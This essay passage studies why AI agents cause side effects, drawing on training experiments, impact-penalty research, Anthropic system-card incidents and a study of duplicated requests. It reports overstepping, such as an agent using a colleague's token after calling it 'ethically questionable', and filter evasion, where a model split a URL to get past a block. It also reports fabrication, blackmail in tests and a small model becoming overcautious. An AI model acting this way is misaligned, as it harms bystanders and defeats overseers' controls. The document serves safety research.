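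Training eliminated the 94 unconfirmed calls and raised task success from 53% to 99%. The researchers then tested the agents in a simulated online shop with unfamiliar tools but the same written rules. In 547 tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds. The trained versions made 24 or 37, depending on the mix of training examples, and paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks. Overall success in the shop still rose from 74% to as much as 83%, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen an improvement.

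Here, training weakened an existing check in situations the training didn't cover. The models only imitated examples, so an outcome reward wasn't the cause. The office examples all showed proper confirmation, but the public examples may have contributed. A program can't check those for proper confirmation because they don't record what each call does to the world. The models had apparently learned to ask before using certain tools rather than before doing something irreversible. Three other small models showed the same increase in the shop, though at least one had rarely called any tool before training and so had few opportunities to do harm.

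The researchers tried to reduce unconfirmed calls by putting the effect labels into the tool descriptions and giving some tools several names. Unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. They also continued training with paired examples of good and bad actions, using three methods that make the bad action less likely. None of the three improved success on unfamiliar tasks compared with more training on good examples alone. One cut unconfirmed calls in the shop from 24 to 5, but success there fell by 16.6 percentage points.

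This seems to conflict with Li and Shi's success with penalties. The results may differ because Li and Shi penalized actions the agent had just chosen while still rewarding it for finishing the task. The office study used scripted mistakes and had no outcome reward. Li and Shi also tested their agents on new instances of familiar tasks, which is easier than testing them with a new set of tools.

One 3-billion-parameter model became overcautious without any penalty in training. Its training recipe added examples in which the right response was to decline because the necessary tool was missing. The model made 0.01 tool calls per shop task, down from 6.2 under the standard recipe. It committed no violations, but its success rate halved.

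### Penalizing impact in general

Rules and effect labels cover only damage that someone has thought of. Years before language-model agents, researchers tried to avoid this by penalizing change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

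Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, the state it is supposed to resemble. The weight β allows for necessary damage, so an agent still gets more reward if it breaks eggs to make an omelette, but less if it breaks a vase it could have walked around.

*Relative reachability* measures side effects as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states, and the agent can reach all four while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves two states within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, here the room with both vases whole. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the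 other.

The baseline is harder to choose. Using the starting state leads to the interference that Amodei and colleagues had foreseen. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent can undo its own work. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

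Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed harm, they simulated both cases forward in time and compared the results. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided all the bad incentives they tested for in small grid worlds. In the configuration example, this method could catch a neighbouring program's crash at midnight, but it would need an accurate simulation of everything that reads the file.

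*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which measures side effects using goals instead of states. It penalizes an action for changing, relative to doing nothing, how much reward the agent could earn if it had some other goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals produced agents that were cautious and still did their tasks. This suggests that, at least in a small grid world, a designer might not need to know what people value to protect some of it.

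*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, with large, randomly generated worlds in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the scoring program lets the world continue after a run ends and averages its state over those later steps, so slow-moving damage still counts. The first agents trained there completed their tasks but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) adapted attainable utility to these worlds with a single auxiliary goal, because learning values for many random goals would have taken far too much experience.

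Choosing the size of the penalty also proved difficult. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports training agents in SafeLife with many penalty weights. On a pattern-building task, every agent scored worse overall than one that did nothing. On a pattern-removal task, weak penalties made little difference, and once the weight passed about 0.35, the agents stopped doing the task before they became safe. These agents too fell into Li and Shi's inaction trap, even though they still had a task reward.

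These measures don't transfer easily to a language-model agent. A computer has too many possible states to average over, and nobody can compute the best achievable result for hundreds of other goals after every command. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the structure of the attainable-utility penalty but use scores from weaker models, and they apply it when the agent chooses an action, not in training. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects in evaluations or used controls outside the model to block risky calls. Some large models are trained with path penalties. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes penalties for badly formatted output and failed tool calls, intended to make training stable and the agent reliable. It also describes a penalty for successful runs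 that are much longer than others on the same task, which could discourage the agent from running checks.

### Hazards nobody listed

Li and Shi wrote their penalties by hand and consider discovering such rules automatically an open problem. In one experiment, they replaced the hand-written rules with three general ones, and the agents learned almost as quickly. The general rules are based on the error messages a tool returns and on whether the tool observes, changes or verifies something or ends the run. Labeling tools this way takes little work, but the labels don't show who else depends on a file.

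For example, an agent can read the configuration file, change the setting and break the neighbouring program without violating any of the office study's three rules, because it read the data first, didn't repeat the write, and made a change that someone can reverse later. Comparing the whole end state would miss this damage too. A developer could add a rule that agents must search for other readers before editing a shared file. The rule would solve the problem for configuration files, but not for a mailing list that another team relies on.

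The office study included a hazard of this kind. Some test requests named a contact whose first name belonged to two people. The system prompt told the agent to ask when information was missing, but none of the office examples in training had shown it asking which person the user meant. One trained version had learned to confirm deletions almost perfectly, yet it invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. Every version scored zero on these requests, including those trained on examples of guessing as a mistake to avoid. The original model had also scored zero, so training on the other hazards neither caused this failure nor helped with it.

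## What deployed agents show about inattention and disregard

Most of the agents in these training experiments were small research models. Far more capable agents now work on real code and real accounts, and their developers publish some of what goes wrong. If the argument is right, an agent that breaks a neighbouring program will have done so because it didn't think about that program. But developers also report agents that recognised a problem and went ahead, and researchers have tested agents that had no way of seeing the damage they did. This last problem is *ignorance*, meaning that the agent lacks a fact it needs, so bringing its existing knowledge to mind wouldn't help.

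### What Anthropic calls reckless

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's testing. A forum post, *claude mythos preview system card*, reproduces its definition of recklessness as cases where the model "appears to ignore commonsensical or explicitly stated safety-related constraints on ...". Anthropic adds that it generally doesn't use the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning, so the definition covers agents that forgot a danger as well as agents that knew about it.

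The post also reproduces two ordinary cases involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end an evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful about this. In the other, the model was preparing code-related material for an Anthropic employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee didn't want.

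The evaluation case closely resembles the configuration example, because a grader that checked only whether the requested evaluation had ended would give full marks. It's much less clear why the model did it. It may have lost track of the warnings by the time it wrote the command, remembered them and gone ahead anyway, or not realised that its command would affect other people's jobs. One reader of the post thought this case was unlike the others in Anthropic's list, since the model had just "carelessly deleted the wrong thing". That may be right, but the description includes none of the model's reasoning.

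Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes two cases where the reasoning is more informative and shows disregard. In the first, a person had told an agent not to edit a running job. The agent and its supervisor, another agent, both acknowledged this in writing, yet the agent cited an instruction from the supervisor as approval to edit the job. In the second, a simulated test, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked. It found a colleague's access token, wrote that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway to submit the change.

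The same card lists a shortcoming that looks more like inattention, in which Claude "risked disrupting a meeting, without checking its memory, which contained a solution". In another test, a user passed on a slightly wrong command from a teammate, and the model had tools to check it. Mythos 5 was more likely than Claude Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Correcting a command afterwards is fine if the mistake only produces an error message, but on a shared server the wrong command may already have done damage.

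### Destructive actions from one model to the next

Anthropic has measured destructive behaviour in several ways, and the results don't show a steady trend. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives failure rates on a "destructive production" test of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In the card itself, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was reckless with tools less often than earlier models but still produced more incidents. It attributes the increase mainly to wider use of the model and partly to worse behaviour in its early versions.

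In Anthropic's automated audit, one model plays the users and sets up the tools in about 1,450 scenarios, and another scores what the tested model does. One score covers "reckless tool-use", which means consequential actions that go beyond the request and could have hard-to-reverse side effects. Mythos 5 did slightly worse on this score than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

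Anthropic also tested destructive actions more directly:

1. It searched its employees' coding sessions for cases where a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database.
2. It cut each session off just before the destructive action.
3. It let each tested model continue for up to eight actions, with another model simulating most of the computer's responses.
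4. Claude Opus 4.7 then rated the actions from 0 to 10 for destructiveness and related qualities.

Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its actions tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. Both models were more destructive than Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls such behaviour rare in absolute terms and says it flags 1–2% of sessions, but does not make clear whether these are the continued sessions or ordinary ones.

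This test measures how readily a model repeats a known mistake, not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work, so a model that was careless in entirely new ways would score well. Models are more likely to repeat mistakes from their own earlier sessions, so Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

Anthropic removed the agents' reasoning and commentary before the judge saw their actions. The scores therefore can't show whether an agent forgot about the other users of a database or thought of them and changed the database anyway.

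Reckless and destructive actions were becoming less common in the Opus models before Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that they fell substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July after the Mythos 5 card, reports no new concerning alignment properties. If outcome training made agents steadily more careless, we might expect the rates to rise from one model to the next. They haven't, but Anthropic was also training its models to behave better, so this is weak evidence of what outcome reward would do alone.

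### Awareness in the activations

The summary of the Mythos 5 card says that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is aware that its reckless and destructive actions are "transgressive" while it carries them out. The detailed findings limit this claim to "some cases".

The evidence comes from the model's activations. Anthropic first trained *probes*, simple detectors of patterns in the activations, to flag concerns such as dishonesty and reward hacking. It ran them on every transcript during most of the training after pretraining. A Claude-based program filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. Another Claude-based program then studied these and other troubling transcripts with a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, with instructions to look for places where the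 activations didn't match the model's stated reasoning.

In one published example, a task needed figures from a public web address, but the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The tool's descriptions of the activations during this step included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In the other example, the model was asked about a missing image and described it in detail, while the tool repeatedly described the model as fabricating.

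If these descriptions are accurate, the model had the rule or the falsehood in mind as it acted, so it showed disregard. In the first example, the action is stronger evidence of this than the description, because an agent that had forgotten about the filter would have no reason to split the address into pieces.

Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can include made-up details. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons with the concept or acts on it. A model that has just read an error message about a blocked address will probably have something about blocking in its activations, whatever it intends.

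Anthropic found these examples with probes for things like dishonesty and with the second program, which looked for conflicts between what the model wrote and what its activations suggested. An agent that deletes a colleague's file without thinking of the colleague isn't being dishonest and has no such conflict. These methods are good at finding disregard but would mostly miss inattention, so the examples can't show which is more common.

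Neither example involves damage to a bystander. In most of the clear cases of disregard, including the running job and the blocked tool, somebody had stated a rule or a system had refused an action. In the configuration example, nobody mentions the neighbouring program. An agent can knowingly break an explicit rule and still fail to notice hazards that nobody has pointed out, so these cases are only weak evidence against step 4 of the argument.

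One finding does resemble the inattention that a penalty on checking might produce. A user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively and to take its time. The model made one tool call, reported no relevant papers, and stopped. The descriptions of its activations included "token budget exhaustion", although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Anthropic thinks a mistaken association with running out of tokens partly caused the early stop, but doesn't say where the association came from. A length penalty in training could have produced it, but so could other things.

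### Damage the agent could not see

An agent sends a payment request, and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent sends it again, the customer may pay twice.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Jiapeng Li studied this problem with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li introduced faults into single requests and compared each of 25,930 runs with a complete record of what the services had done. These are the results for the six strongest models.

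| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the confirmation got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It went through, but the server reported an error | An error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and went through 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | A success message | 74% |

The strong models almost never duplicated a request when only the confirmation was missing, because they looked for the result of the first request before trying again. According to the argument, this is the kind of check that should disappear. Li points out that many earlier studies of how agents recover from tool failures scored only task success, so duplicates went unpenalized. If these models were trained with the same kind of scoring, it didn't remove the check. But their developers may have graded duplicates, and Li's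 instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Two weaker models made duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost confirmation and 47% of runs with a misleading error.

When the request was still in progress, the same check led to duplicates. The agents found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. All 123 runs in which the agents waited at least a minute before resending still ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose listings update late, and the agents had allowed for that delay but not for the delay in the request itself.

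Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose an agent always completes its task when the first request never arrives. It must then resend the request within some time *T*. If the first request instead goes through so late that its effect becomes visible only after *T*, the agent sees the same thing until *T* as if the request had never arrived, so it resends the request and creates a duplicate.

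Waiting is safe when the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that made the agent wait two minutes and then check got the right result in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84% of runs, which took about 50 simulated minutes on average.

Changing the tools worked much better. An *idempotency key* is a label that the agent attaches to a request so that sending the request again with the same label has no effect. Originally, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. When Li let every request that could create a duplicate carry one, the agents used them in 98% of runs and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate for requests still in progress fell from 61% to 9% in the four models that he tested this way, without any retraining. The remaining duplicates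 came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also reduced duplicates without changing the model, by adding software that checks whether the first request took effect before allowing another. This helps agents that forget to check, but it can't detect a request that is still in progress. In Li's experiments, 68% of runs with such a request still produced a duplicate despite a similar check.

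When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw a normal success message. If the tool accepted no key, the agent could not have prevented the duplicate, so this is pure ignorance. Requests still in progress are a more mixed case, because the agent couldn't know what had happened to its request but could have considered that a timed-out request might still go through, and asked somebody. When a service had no listing to check, the strong models asked the simulated human operator in 87% of runs with a hidden effect, and the duplicate rate was 13%. When they could check a listing, the duplicate rate was about 30%. The agents evidently handled uncertainty well when it was obvious, but trusted an empty listing too much.

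In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. It usually had no reason to suspect a duplicate, so most of these reports don't look like attempts to hide one.

### Other training behind the same behaviour

None of these models learned only from outcome rewards. Anthropic says that after pretraining it tried to train Mythos 5 to follow a *constitution*, a document describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude. It also pays people to choose between possible responses and to test its models for safety. If Mythos 5 deletes the wrong file, the cause could be outcome training or something the other training failed to correct.

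Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists several ways a model can come to misbehave. Training may reward the bad behaviour directly, or reward something else that leads to it in new situations. The model may also have learned the behaviour from human text before any training with rewards, and later training may not have removed it. Anthropic believes this last process explains why Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests. A careless habit could have the same origin. The update also excludes "honest mistakes" from the risks it assesses, a category that would presumably include much accidental damage.

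Anthropic sees some link between training and problems in deployment, having found similar behaviour in training, such as an agent giving itself more access when something blocked it. It checks tasks for faulty rewards before training and fixed many, but it missed some. This is stronger evidence that training can reward breaking rules than that it makes agents overlook bystanders.

Training can also reduce recklessness. According to Anthropic, all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved versions from before some of its most effective training interventions. An outsider can't tell which interventions worked, or whether they taught the model to notice hazards or to respect them. The Mythos 5 card includes a review by Mythos Preview, which had access to many of the company's internal discussions. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results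 of decisions to improve other aspects of the model, but the review doesn't identify those regressions or decisions.

Published incidents probably understate inattention and ignorance relative to disregard, because Anthropic can report only the damage that somebody noticed and traced to an agent. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch an agent that writes "this will affect other users" and proceeds. But if an agent breaks a program without mentioning it, and the program crashes a week later, people may never connect the crash to the agent.

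### Telling ignorance, inattention and disregard apart

Four simple tests would help to separate them. In the configuration example, the clearest results would look like this.

| Test | Ignorance | Inattention | Disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask another copy of the model what the edit could break | Can't say | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| Remind the agent of something it already knows | Little change | Breaks fewer programs | Little change |
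| Forbid it to break other programs | Little change | Breaks fewer programs | Breaks fewer only if it obeys |
| Read its activations just before the edit | No sign of the hazard | Little or no sign | Clear sign |

The question should go to another copy of the model with the same files, because asking the working agent would also remind it. Separating general knowledge from facts about the case also helps. Nearly any current model can probably state that changing a shared file may break other programs, since it learned this in pretraining, but it may be unable to find out which programs read this particular file. In Li's experiments, a model might correctly state that a timed-out request can still go through but be unable to tell whether its own will.

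A reminder must not give the agent new information. "Remember that other programs may share files" is a reminder, but "The billing program reads this file" might tell the agent something new. If the agent becomes more careful after the second sentence, it may only have lacked that information before. An agent that seeks reward might also take either sentence as a hint about how it will be graded.

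Li ran a version of this test by removing the instruction to perform every action exactly once. The weaker and faster models then created markedly more duplicates, while the strongest were unaffected. The weaker ones evidently knew how to check but often did so only when prompted, which looks like inattention. However, the instruction was a statement of what the user wanted as well as a reminder of the risk, so without it some models may have known about the risk but not thought it worth checking for.

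Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models respond to timeouts. The models should have reused a valid key, but they also saw an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". The rules for using keys were the same both times, so Luna could evidently follow them and the first label misled it. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes with either wording. Testing only one wording of a reminder could mislead a researcher just as easily, so a fair test needs several.

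Forbidding the damage is the best test for stubborn disregard. If an agent repeats the prohibition in its reasoning and breaks the program anyway, it has not forgotten. If it obeys, the result is ambiguous, because the prohibition also reminds it of the hazard. Anthropic ran a similar test with tasks that were impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. An overeager agent would write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 did this less when instructions discouraged it, although it remained slightly worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 under every instruction. So the model doesn't simply ignore instructions, but this doesn't show whether it already recognised that inventing an email was wrong.

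An agent's activations can reveal a hazard that the agent never mentions. This doesn't prove that the agent disregarded the hazard, because an internal response can persist after it stops influencing the agent's actions. A researcher who relied on a probe alone would wrongly conclude that such an agent knew and didn't care, when the information never reached the process that chose its action.

Changing the activations would give stronger evidence. Anthropic did this when it studied awareness of graders in Mythos 5, using another version of the model. It took the difference between the activations after a phrase about writing code and those after a similar phrase that mentioned training and grading, and treated this difference as a direction representing awareness of graders. Suppressing that direction mainly changed the model's style of presentation.

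The same method could contrast "editing a file" with "editing a file that other programs use". If strengthening the difference made the agent search before editing, the agent had the knowledge but wasn't using it. If the agent then mentioned the other programs and broke them anyway, inattention wasn't the main problem.

All these tests need many runs because the failures are rare. If an agent does something destructive in 2% of runs and a reminder halves that rate, it takes about 1,200 runs with the reminder and 1,200 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. Continuing old sessions from just before the damage could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If an agent repeats the damage in 40% of those continuations and a reminder halves the rate, about 40 runs with the reminder and 40 without are enough. Anthropic already has such sessions, so it could add a reminder, a prohibition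 or neither to each one and keep the model's reasoning for the judge to read.
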